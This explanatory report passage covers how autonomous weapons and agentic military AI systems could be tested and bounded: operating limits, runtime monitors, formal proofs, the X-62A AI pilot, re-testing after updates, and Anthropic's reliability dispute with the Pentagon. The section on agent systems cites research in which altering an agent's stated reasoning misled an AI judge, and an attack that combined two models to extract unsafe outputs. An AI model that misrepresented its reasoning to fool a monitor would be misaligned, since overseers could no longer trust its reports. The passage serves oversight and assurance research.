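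*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) could improve the inputs to these forecasts. Its method uses a model's internal activity to steer sampling towards rare outcomes, so researchers can estimate very small probabilities for individual requests. This should help with requests that would otherwise require huge numbers of repeated attempts, but the forecast would still depend on later requests resembling earlier ones.

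### DARPA's two programmes

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is paying for work on both parts of the problem: how well an AI system performs and whether it behaves acceptably. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, the AIQ programme will test the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system can do and when. The agency criticises current tests for resembling the quizzes people take, because a model that answers a question correctly may get a reworded version wrong.

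AIQ concentrates on generative AI, so even if it succeeds, its results might not apply directly to a munition's recogniser. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), some teams develop theories that predict a model's outputs and come with formal guarantees, while Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million contract, builds tools to check those predictions against large, current models. This arrangement is sound because the teams don't check their own claims.

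The result Kitware had reported by December 2025 was a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record the conditions, limits and claims for each test of an AI system. Such cards would help assessors, who often have to work out what a score refers to. But they fall far short of a guarantee, and AIQ does not appear to have produced one for any weapon so far.

The other programme, ASIMOV, aims to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. They are building software that generates many variations of a scenario with increasing ethical difficulty. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

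Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme. The contractor CoVar said in a press release carried by the Bend Bulletin that it had developed GEARS under the programme, as a tool for designing scenarios and examining their dilemmas. DARPA has also funded *REBAR* (2026), a proposed reference benchmark for the ethical readiness of autonomous systems. There seem to be no public scores for an actual weapon.

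*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a similar idea, which illustrates what these benchmarks may leave out. A digital copy of an autonomous weapon would be tested in a simulator that keeps generating new situations where the weapon has to trade the protection of its own side against proportionality. The example assumes that the weapon already has trustworthy target recognition and reliable scores for both values, which are the hardest things to establish for the munition. A weapon that weighs every dilemma well could still kill a farmer because it mistook his tractor for a tank.

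### What UNIDIR's scenarios can supply

Testers who want to know which situations to try can now start from a public catalogue. UNIDIR published Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*

Twenty-nine scenarios cover a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, on land, at sea and in the air. A further set covers a war between Alpha and an armed group.

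In scenario Land-105, Alpha's soldiers have to secure a minor road that farmers and market traffic are still using. A supply convoy approaches as Beta's infantry gather near a bend, and dust and roadside plants make it hard to see. The catalogue lists three possible roles for an autonomous weapon: patrolling the route, escorting the convoy, or stopping the enemy from dispersing afterwards. It also lists five things that could vary, such as the amount of civilian traffic and the distance to the target, with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version of each.

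A single scenario therefore gives 243 combinations for each role and 729 in all. About a dozen would cover every pair. A testing team that started with these would be less likely to forget, say, the case where armed people look just like civilians. Persi Paoli and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a scenario to the technical requirements a weapon would have to meet for lawful use there, which could give testers something to measure.

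The catalogue contains no pictures, sensor data, failure rates or pass marks. It deliberately omits particular weapons, doctrines and rules of engagement so that states can compare their reasoning without revealing secrets, and it leaves all legal conclusions to its users. It also doesn't estimate how often each version of a condition would occur. A tester would need those frequencies to combine results from the 243 variations into a failure rate, just as the planner in the earlier example needed to know the share of flights over villages.

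The conditions are also described in words rather than numbers. "Continuous civilian traffic" might mean 20 vehicles an hour to one state and 500 to another, and both could report that their weapon had passed the adverse version of Land-105. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask users to mark anything they add to a scenario, which would reveal the difference if states published their additions. A testing team would first have to count the vehicles on a comparable road in wartime and then put that many on the range.

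## Can limits on where and how a weapon operates make it assessable?

If testers can't show that the munition is safe over farmland in general, its makers can make a narrower claim, such as that it is safe over one stretch of dry fields, in daylight, for ten minutes at a time. Testers could survey those fields, count the tractors and fly enough trials to support the claim. Shrinking the operating envelope like this moves a weapon some way from a complex domain towards a restricted one. It works best when a clock, a navigation system or the number of warheads enforces the limits, and less well when the weapon must detect from its own sensors whether it is still within them.

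*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts the possible controls into three groups: restricting the weapon's settings, controlling the surroundings in which it operates, and having people supervise it. Each control narrows what the weapon might strike, where and when. After working through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, the researchers concluded that no single combination of controls was likely to suit every case.

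The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, which does not bind states, contains many of the same limits. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of autonomous engagements. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person's involvement, and that users can deactivate it in time or it deactivates or destroys itself. The draft also included a limit restricting use to military objects, but the ICRC noted that this was no longer in the text by July 2026.

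### Which uncertainty each limit reduces

A limit on area determines which places assessors have to survey. If the crew reduces the search area from 20 square kilometres to two, someone can check every barn and put the school on a list of places the munition must not strike. A family could still drive into the area afterwards. A limit on duration makes that less likely, because less can change in ten minutes than in a day. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want weapons that operate for long periods to have tighter limits of other kinds.

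Restricting the munition to tanks reduces uncertainty about whether its targets are lawful, because a tank's military status is stable. But the recogniser, the part that assessors trust least, enforces this limit. Boulanin and colleagues warn that describing targets by their technical features is not enough by itself, because a person's or object's legal protection can change quickly.

Keeping civilians out of the area reduces the harm from every kind of error, including those nobody has thought of. Forces already do this around some mines and air-defence systems. At sea and in the air they can declare a zone closed to civilian traffic, and on land they can put up fences and warning signs or broadcast warnings. These measures are hardest to maintain in populated areas, where an assessor would want them most. Users must still judge whether each attack is lawful, because civilians who miss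 or ignore a warning are still civilians.

A limit on the number of engagements caps the total harm, and a smaller warhead reduces the harm from each engagement, but neither makes a mistake less likely.

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that restricting a weapon's settings would be enough in most combat, because conditions change too much. They think users could do without live supervision only in narrow circumstances, where the weapon attacks objects and the other controls make it certain enough that civilians are not at risk.

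### Ten minutes, or a quieter road

Suppose 30 civilian vehicles and no tanks pass through the munition's view each hour, and the recogniser has a false-alarm rate of 1% per vehicle. The expected number of false alarms in an hour is 30 × 0.01, or 0.3. If the crew limits the search to ten minutes, about five vehicles pass and the expected number falls to 0.05. If the crew keeps the full hour but chooses a track that only one vehicle uses, it falls to 0.01.

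The table adds two other figures, which assume that errors are independent. The last column gives the number of vehicles testers would have to fly past without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of flights cause one.

| Limit | Civilian vehicles | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, busy road | 30 | 0.3 | 26% | 8,943 |
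| Ten minutes, busy road | 5 | 0.05 | 5% | 1,491 |
| One hour, quiet track | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 299 |

To keep the error rate per flight below 1%, the recogniser must make an error on fewer than about one vehicle in 3,000 if the flight encounters 30 vehicles, but on fewer than one in 100 if it encounters only one, as on the quiet track. Showing that a flight meets this limit therefore takes a thirtieth as much testing for the quiet track, which can make an otherwise impossible test programme feasible in a few weeks.

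The recogniser is no more accurate on the quiet track. The claim now depends on the vehicle count, which could be wrong. If ten vehicles use the track that hour instead of one, the chance of a false alarm rises to almost 10%. But counting vehicles is a familiar job, and the crew can repeat the count shortly before launch.

### A cap that needs no prediction

Suppose the crew launches 40 munitions, each with one warhead, for an hour over busy roads like the one in the table. If each has a 26% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, together they would hit about ten. That forecast depends on a measured false-alarm rate, and the real rate could be far higher if the recogniser encounters an unfamiliar trailer or a clever enemy deceives it. But even if the recogniser classified everything it detected as a target, the munitions could make at most 40 wrongful engagements, a limit an assessor can check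 by counting warheads.

The cap also ends any chain reaction in which one burning wreck attracts the next munition. If the worst case is tolerable, the cap can make much of the argument about the recogniser unnecessary. In a desert with two abandoned farms, 40 munitions could do little harm to civilians however badly the recogniser performed. Near a town, 40 wrongful engagements would be catastrophic, so the assessors would also need strong evidence about the recogniser.

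A cap on engagements does not limit how many people die in each one. If each of 40 munitions could hit a bus carrying 50 people, the worst case would be 2,000 deaths, so assessors also need to know the warhead's effects and how many people could be near each strike. The cap also covers only one launch, so a force that launched 40 munitions every day for 30 days could make 1,200 wrongful engagements without exceeding it.

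Physical limits are more reliable than programmed ones. An autonomous gun with 500 rounds might have software that stops it after five engagements, but the limit then depends on that software. Loading fewer rounds is cruder, but assessors can trust it more easily.

### Runtime monitors and simple fallbacks

To enforce limits on area and duration, engineers can add a runtime monitor. The munition's learned software proposes an action, such as flying on or diving, and the monitor compares the munition's position and the time since launch with the limits. If the action would exceed a limit, a switch gives control to a fallback controller, a much simpler program that might only turn the munition round or end the flight. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design, the recovery block,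 in which a checker tests a component's output and switches to an alternative component if the output fails.

The monitor and the fallback can be small programs that engineers check line by line, even if nobody can explain the learned software. Assessors then only need evidence that the monitor detects every approach to the boundary and that the fallback always turns the munition in time, whatever the learned software proposes.

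The monitor has to act before the munition reaches the boundary. Suppose the munition flies at 30 metres a second, the switch takes two seconds, and the tightest possible turn has a radius of 190 metres. If the munition is heading straight for the boundary, it will travel another 250 metres towards it before it stops getting closer. If its estimated position could also be wrong by 250 metres, the monitor has to act 500 metres from the boundary. A search area of four by five kilometres then shrinks to three by four, or from 20 square kilometres to 12. An area one kilometre square would shrink to nothing, which limits how small an area a force can set for this munition.

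Monitors suit limits that engineers can express as numbers, such as coordinates the weapon must stay within. A rule like "do not attack tractors" is harder to program, because a monitor that could tell a tractor from a tank would be a second recogniser and would need the same evidence as the first. Hawkins and colleagues consider defining the right bounds one of the biggest difficulties in using monitors. The monitor should also be independent of what it checks. If it takes its position from the same satellite receiver as the navigation software, jamming will disrupt both at once.

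The fallback can be dangerous too. A faulty aircraft can often fly straight and level until a pilot takes over, but a munition has no such obvious safe option. Fragments may fall on a village if it destroys itself, a child may find it if it lands unexploded, and it may endanger its own crew if it returns. The Geneva draft allows self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, and assessors would have to compare these options for the area in question.

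### What a formal proof covers

A small invented network shows how engineers can prove behaviour without testing every input. The network turns the munition back when it nears the boundary. Its inputs are $d$, the estimated distance to the boundary in kilometres, and $w$, the crosswind on a scale from −1 to 1. It calculates

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1 - d + 0.2w), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ d - 0.2w), \qquad y = 3h_1 - h_2$$

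and turns the munition back if $y$ is positive. The engineers want to prove that this happens whenever $d$ is between 0 and 0.5. In that range, $h_1$ is at least $1 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and $h_2$ is at most $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$. So $y$ is at least $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$, which is positive. The proof covers infinitely many combinations of distance and wind, which no number of test flights could do.

Larger networks are harder to verify because the ranges widen from one layer to the next until they no longer prove anything, and the software that searches for a proof has to consider separately whether each "max" gives zero or something else. Thirty such units have more than a billion combinations. Good programs can rule out most of them in groups, which is how researchers obtained the Reluplex proofs about a collision-avoidance system with five inputs. For an image recogniser, engineers can usually prove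 only something much narrower, such as that slightly brightening or darkening the pixels of one stored picture will not change its label from "tractor" to "tank". A picture of the same tractor from the other side needs another proof.

Every proof is about a model of the world. Here $d$ is the munition's estimated distance from the boundary, so if jamming makes the estimate wrong by two kilometres, the munition will turn back in the wrong place even though the mathematics is correct. The proof also assumes that the wind stays within the stated range and that the munition turns when the network commands it to.

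Hawkins and colleagues say that developers who use formal proof must show that the proved property captures the safety requirement, and that their model is close enough to the real system and its surroundings. They advise caution with proofs for autonomous systems and want developers to combine them with testing. For the munition, a proof would probably be most useful for the monitor and the fallback, because engineers can state exactly what those have to do.

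### An AI pilot with 200 limits

The US Air Force has used a safety monitor to let AI fly a fighter jet, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 on which its Test Pilot School tests flight-control software. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI software flew the X-62A in dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The demonstrations began in 2023 and continued in 2024, according to DARPA's programme page, *ACE*. The software had learned to dogfight on its own, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so engineers had no written set of combat rules to check.

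The team put several safeguards around the AI. The aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that monitors over 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. Engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently. They never had to during the dogfights, according to an Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

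The team also widened the envelope in steps. Early flights used simulated adversaries and weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in these flights but some differences from the simulations. Against real opponents, the team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, covering 2,000 feet takes just over a second, so a pilot who noticed an error at the closest point would have had almost no time to correct it.

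In less than a year, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Breaking Defense reported that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. Nobody could have fully assessed each version at that pace. The team could probably work so fast because the evidence that the safety trips and the pilots could be relied on did not depend on which version of the AI was flying.

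This is good evidence that a force can fly a learned controller without first understanding it, if the force has other safeguards that it does understand. It is weaker evidence about the AI. DARPA says the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight, but the agency is describing its own programme, and the results of the first dogfights are classified. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, 21 flights without a failure would rule out only a failure rate above 13%. More importantly for the munition, the safety trips were there to keep the aircraft flying safely, not to judge whether a target was lawful, and no comparable list of 200 numbers exists for that judgement.

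### The SACE method, step by step

The University of York's SACE method shows how to combine limits, monitors and tests into a single argument. Its authors first issued it in 2022 and revised it in July 2026. They wrote it for autonomous systems in general, with examples such as delivery robots, cars and insulin pumps. It has eight stages, applied here to the munition:

1. **Describe the operating context.** The developers list what the munition does without a person, the conditions in which it will do it, and the situations likely to arise. The level of detail matters. For example, a robot's developers who list "doors" but not "glass doors" may miss the ones its laser sensor cannot detect. "Farm vehicles" could hide the tractor with the long pipe in the same way.
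2. **Identify hazardous scenarios.** At each decision, the developers compare what is really there with what the software has recorded, and go through every option. There may be a tractor or a tank, the software may have recorded either, and the munition may attack or hold off, which makes eight cases.
3. **Define safe operation.** The developers write safety requirements and, where necessary, a smaller envelope for use after a fault. A shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed. A munition that loses its satellite signal might attack only near the centre of its area, or not at all.
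4. **Divide the requirements among the parts.** "Never attack outside the area" might become a maximum position error for the navigation system and a maximum reaction time for the monitor. Someone has to check that the parts together still achieve what the original requirement intended.
5. **Design for failure.** The developers consider backups, ways to recover from faults, and runtime monitors. The backups should differ from what they replace, because two identical cameras will both fail in the same glare.
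6. **Look for dangerous failures in the design.** Engineers go through each part with prompts such as "other than" (the software classifies an object as something else) and "erroneous but credible" (the output is wrong but looks right). They then change the design, add requirements or tighten the limits, and check that the change has not introduced a new danger.
7. **Plan for operation outside the envelope.** The developers show how the munition will detect that it has left, what it will do next, and how it can re-enter or hand over control safely.
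8. **Verify the requirements.** The developers justify their mix of tests, simulations and proofs, and explain why it covers enough of the envelope.

Each stage ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage because of what they discover at a later one.

For weapons, the most valuable part of SACE is probably the separate claim about safety outside the envelope, which a developer who tests only in good conditions could otherwise leave out. SACE takes the definition of "safe enough" as given. It covers one system at a time, up to the point of deployment, and leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance. Assessors of a weapon would also have to consider the enemy, other munitions nearby and the law.

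### Leaving the envelope without noticing

The boundary of an envelope can be hard to detect even when its definition looks clear. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work safely in rain but not in snow. If rain turns to sleet and then to snow, its software has no clear point at which to stop. Sensors also take time to respond, drift as they age and give noisy readings. Near the boundary, a system may switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside".

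Developers can make this easier by setting the working limit inside the true one. A drone that is safe in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour might turn back at 12. They can also use a substitute measurement. In another of SACE's examples, a car uses the rain sensor for its automatic wipers. Its limit is the threshold for fast wiping, because that is below the heaviest rain its envelope allows. The munition has no such substitute for "few civilians nearby". Its camera can count vehicles, but only by using the same recogniser whose errors the limit is meant to guard against.

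Even rare failures to detect the boundary can account for much of the risk. Suppose 2% of flights leave the envelope, and the munition fails to detect one in ten of these departures. If half of the undetected departures end in a wrongful engagement, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate of wrongful engagements. If tests inside the envelope show a rate of 0.1%, the undetected departures roughly double it, and more testing inside the envelope would not reveal them. Testers therefore have to fly the munition across the boundary deliberately, in both directions, and record how often and how quickly it responds.

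### Stopping a weapon that nobody can reach

A stop command works only if the munition receives it. An enemy who jams the link to make the munition miss may also unintentionally prevent the crew from calling off an attack on a tractor. The crew can instead send permission to attack every second and set the munition to break off if it receives none for three seconds. Jamming then stops the attack, but this gives the enemy an easy defence, and a force that bought autonomous munitions because they work despite jamming will be tempted to turn the feature off.

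A timer in the munition needs no link and is much harder to interfere with, but it cannot respond to anything unexpected. A ten-minute timer, for example, would not stop the munition from attacking a bus in the ninth minute. The Geneva draft's wording would allow a state to provide a timer without a remote stop command.

Even with a working link, a supervisor may not intervene in time. SACE mentions experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. A diving munition may hit its target in six seconds. Boulanin and colleagues quote a commander in charge of Patriot batteries in 2003, who described the supervisor's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

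Supervisors can trust a system too little as well as too much. Boulanin and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where operators ignored correct information from their own system.

More supervisors would help up to a point. The study reports a rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people a group of robots needs:

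$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of vehicles, $N_p$ is the number of payloads they carry, and the additional person is a safety officer. For 40 munitions with one payload each, the rule gives 81 people. Few forces would buy autonomous munitions and then assign 81 people to watch them, so an assessor should be sceptical of any safety claim that relies on close supervision of a large group.

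### What limits cost, and why they widen

Limits also make a weapon less useful, and some of them protect civilians less than the table suggests. Suppose two tanks an hour also use the busy road, at random times, and the recogniser detects every one. If the munition searches for an hour, it will attack something on about 90% of flights, and 13% of its attacks will be on civilian vehicles. If it searches for ten minutes, it will attack something on only 32% of flights, but 13% of its attacks will still be on civilian vehicles, because the shorter search reduces the number of tanks and tractors it encounters in the same proportion.

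A force that wants to destroy as many tanks as before will launch almost three times as many munitions and hit just as many civilian vehicles. The ten-minute limit therefore reduces harm per flight but not per tank destroyed, though it still helps by keeping the survey up to date. If the two tanks use the quiet track instead, only about 0.5% of attacks will be on civilian vehicles. Choosing a place with fewer civilians therefore protects them better than shortening the search, but only if the enemy's tanks go there, and an enemy who learns about the limit can park beside the school instead.

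Commanders who lose targets this way will ask for wider limits, and they will often have a clean safety record to support the request. That record comes from ten-minute flights over empty fields, so it is poor evidence about the safety of an hour-long flight over a village. Small extensions are particularly hard to refuse because each one looks reasonable, but ten successive increases of 10% would make the search area 2.6 times its original size.

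The Geneva draft would stop a munition's software from significantly changing its own mission parameters, but the munition's users could still change them. An assessment should therefore state who may relax each limit and what new evidence they would need. Software limits are also easier to relax than physical ones. A crew can change a ten-minute flight limit in a menu within seconds, but it cannot easily keep a munition in the air for an hour if the battery lasts ten minutes.

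## How long does an assessment stay valid when the system changes?

A weapon's assessment goes out of date even if nobody widens the weapon's limits. Suppose the munition completes 2,995 flights in spring without a false alarm, enough to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. By autumn its makers have retrained the recogniser, a supplier has changed the camera, and the enemy has started hiding tanks under hay. The spring flights still show how one version behaved in one set of conditions, but their value in autumn depends on which of these changes affect the munition's performance.

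### How evidence expires

Some changes are deliberate, and these at least leave a record, such as a version number or a purchase order. Retraining replaces the recogniser's internal numbers. A software update may leave the recogniser unchanged but alter how many matches the munition needs before it attacks. A new camera changes the pictures that reach the recogniser, even if the software stays the same.

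The record of a weapon that learns in use is less informative. If each munition could adjust its own recogniser after every flight, 40 initially identical reusable munitions would be 40 different weapons after a month, and testing one would provide little evidence about the others. Developers can prevent this by freezing the recogniser before issuing the munitions.

Memory can cause a similar problem in a system with frozen software. Suppose a reconnaissance drone stores a note that a barn is a "probable tank shelter", and its software is more likely to report vehicles near such places. A week later, the drone may report a tractor near the barn that it would have ignored during testing, even though its version number hasn't changed.

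Opponents can make evidence out of date even if the weapon doesn't change, so evidence about deception needs an earlier expiry date than evidence about the engine. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy has a 10% chance each week of discovering a decoy that works. The chance that the evidence about decoys still holds is 81% after two weeks, 48% after seven weeks and about 6% after half a year. The real weekly chance would be hard to estimate.

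### Why a small repair can change distant behaviour

The numbers inside a learned recogniser contribute to its answers about many different objects, so a change that corrects one answer can alter others. A toy recogniser with two measurements shows how. Let $a$ be how strongly a picture shows a long, thin shape like a gun barrel, and $b$ how strongly it shows tracks, both from 0 to 1. The munition attacks if the score $s$ is positive:

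$$s = 2a + b - 2$$

This version attacks tractors that are towing a pipe. Engineers add pictures of such tractors to the training data, retrain the recogniser, and get

$$s = a + 2b - 1.5$$

| Vehicle | $a$ | $b$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tractor towing a pipe | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Bulldozer | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

After the repair, the munition spares the tractor and still attacks the tank, but it also attacks bulldozers, which it spared before. Training reduced the weight given to the barrel and increased the weight given to the tracks so that the munition would still recognise tanks. Engineers fixing a problem with tractors had no particular reason to check bulldozers. A real recogniser can have millions of such weights, so nobody can tell from them which other vehicles an update has affected.

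### What re-testing can catch

Testers can keep a library of recorded images and run both the old and new versions on all of them. They should compare the results image by image, because the total number of errors can fall even when the update introduces new ones. Suppose the old version mistakes 100 of 10,000 civilian vehicles for tanks and the new one mistakes 60. The update may have corrected 80 errors and introduced 40. If those 40 include construction vehicles, a commander whose search area contains a building site would want to know.

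Flight trials are much slower, and strictly speaking, the count of clean flights restarts after each update. At 20 flights a day, a developer who updates the munition every month gets about 600 flights per version. Even if all 600 are clean, they support only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5%. With weekly updates, there are 140 flights per version and the limit rises to 2.1%. So a developer who updates often can't prove a low error rate from new flights alone.

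Running the old and new versions on the same recordings can keep much of the earlier evidence usable. Suppose the two versions give the same answers on 30,000 recorded pictures, each of a different vehicle, drawn from the conditions of use. By the formula for clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on fewer than 0.01% of such pictures. Most of the old evidence then applies to the new version, with a small allowance for undetected disagreements. An update that fixes something will produce some disagreements, but people can inspect those one at a time.

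The library contains only what the old camera recorded where the old software pointed it, and nothing the enemy has invented since. If the library has no recordings of bulldozers, the new toy recogniser could pass and then attack the first bulldozer it encounters.

### What should count as a material change?

A material change is one large enough to require a new review, but neither the Geneva draft nor the Pentagon's directive defines how large that is. Size is also a poor guide to whether a new review is needed. Lowering the recogniser's confidence threshold from 90% to 80% changes only one number but could double the attacks on tractors, while engineers could rewrite thousands of lines of code in the maintenance log without affecting any attack.

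It would be better to ask whether the change could alter what the weapon attacks and with what effect, or whether its users could still foresee and stop an attack. By this test some changes outside the weapon are material too. Assessors would not have to repeat everything each time:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | Comparison on recorded pictures, then a sample of flights in each claimed condition |
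| New camera | New recordings and flights, because the old pictures no longer represent what the recogniser receives |
| Larger warhead | Effects on people near the target; the evidence about recognition still holds |
| Different region | Survey of the area and trials with local vehicles |
| New enemy decoy | Trials against a hostile team that uses it |

Small changes also add up. If each of 20 updates alters the system's answers on 0.5% of pictures, the final version could differ from the first on up to 10% of them, even though no single update looked important. Testers should compare each new version with the last fully assessed version as well as with the one just before it.

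*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points to a way to avoid a full review for every update. American guidance on medical devices allows plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance. A plan for the munition might let its makers add pictures of new tractors, provided they keep the same camera and threshold and find no new false alarms in the recordings. The makers would have to agree the limits before they knew which update they wanted.

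A plan like this works only if someone declares the change. Richard and colleagues also describe a trigger that reopens the approval when a shift in behaviour is measured, even if nobody has declared an update. This trigger matters most for systems that keep a memory.

### Command systems built on AI agents

An AI agent is a general-purpose model, usually a language model, combined with software that gives it a goal, a memory and tools such as database searches. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, often many times. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) announced a system of such agents called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department states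 that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing throughout its development and use.

Richard and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, asked how much confidence current testing methods could justify in systems of this kind. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. By analysing each practice, they identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test, which fall into four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight. The examples in the table come from scenarios they invented.

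| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack look like the same kind of action |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs beforehand | An agent that tracks ships chooses which sensors to query |
| Specifiability | The connected systems and tools are fixed before deployment | An ally's system joins during the operation, with its own rules of engagement |
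| Stability | Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step affects the next, so two staffs with the same problem can get different plans |
| Stability | Evidence remains valid until someone declares a change | The agent carries its memory from one watch to the next |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and a misreading of the commander's intent can look like a response to new intelligence |
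| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Three agents write supply, strike and reconnaissance plans that are valid separately but assume different troop positions |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Recommendations arrive faster than officers can check them, and approval becomes routine |

The ship-tracking example shows how evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing. An officer coming on watch takes over the agent's picture of the sea, which mixes sensor observations with the agent's inferences from earlier ones, and the officer cannot tell the two apart. Those inferences affect what the agent does next, but because the software has not changed, nothing in current practice prompts a new test.

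Richard and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in using test results to predict how a system will behave in use. A programme could run every required test, report the results honestly, and still have little reason to expect the system to behave the same way in the field. They inferred this from descriptions of the testing methods and the agents, without running trials. Their reasoning is persuasive, but they didn't measure how much less reliable the evidence becomes.

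### Which claims testers could still support

Richard and colleagues do not think that public evidence supports a broad claim that an agent system will behave acceptably. They think testers could recover narrower claims if the methods mature, and derive ten for the first three groups:

- **Specifiability:** the agent has a bounded mission; testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks acceptable; and software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen.
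- **Stability:** testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and correct bad information everywhere it has spread.
- **Composability:** testers can renew their confidence in the parts after assembly, observe what the agents pass to one another, trace errors to their origin, and detect behaviour that only the group produces.

The idea of a bounded mission comes partly from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and draw test cases from that list. Richard and colleagues accept that a military operation is much harder to describe in advance, because an enemy is trying to change it. Explicit rules, such as which actions need prior authorisation, are easier to test, but like runtime monitors, they work only if someone can write the rule.

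Testers measure ordinary variation by running the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs, so an apparent improvement of that size could be luck.

Long sequences of steps are also hard to judge. Testers sometimes use another language model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues consider such judges better for exploration than for certification. They cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

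Their most useful suggestion for continued assessment is probably a frozen twin, a copy of the system kept exactly as testers certified it. Testers periodically give the twin and the fielded system the same sample of live inputs and compare the results. If the results differ by more than ordinary variation, the fielded system has changed, and testers can alter individual memories while holding everything else constant to find the cause. The copy needs to be fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can absorb a slow decline without raising an alarm.

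Richard and colleagues did not assess supervisability. Doing so would require experiments with human operators, and testers can't judge whether an operator trusts a system too much until they have measured how well the system performs. This is a large omission because the Department's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Richard and colleagues also do not settle how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new review. They acknowledge that classified programmes may be more advanced than the public record shows, and that many of the newer methods are still untested in military command.

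### What carries over to weapons

The study excludes older kinds of machine learning and systems that follow fixed rules, so it does not cover a munition like the one in these examples. A munition with frozen software and no memory avoids some of the problems the study describes, because its objective stays fixed and one flight can't influence the next. Two of the study's warnings still apply. Evidence can concern a version that is no longer in use, and parts that passed their tests separately can fail together.

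Other findings apply poorly to weapons because a weapon acts on its own conclusions, whereas staff can reject a bad plan. Some of the safeguards in the study also work by restoring an earlier state or reversing an action. Nobody can reverse a strike, so a weapon needs checks that work before the attack.

A force may also combine the two kinds of system. Suppose an agent selects reports and uses them to choose the 20 square kilometres that the munition will search. If the agent's memory still contains last month's record that a road is empty, the agent may send the munition over a column of refugees. The agent's maker could truthfully say that it selects no targets, and the munition could behave as it did in its trials. The assessment must therefore treat the agent and the munition as one system.

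### Anthropic and the Pentagon on reliability

In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

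In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but argued that they need guardrails that do not exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but the Department had not accepted. In its later lawsuit, Anthropic repeated its judgment that Claude could not "safely or reliably" power such weapons.

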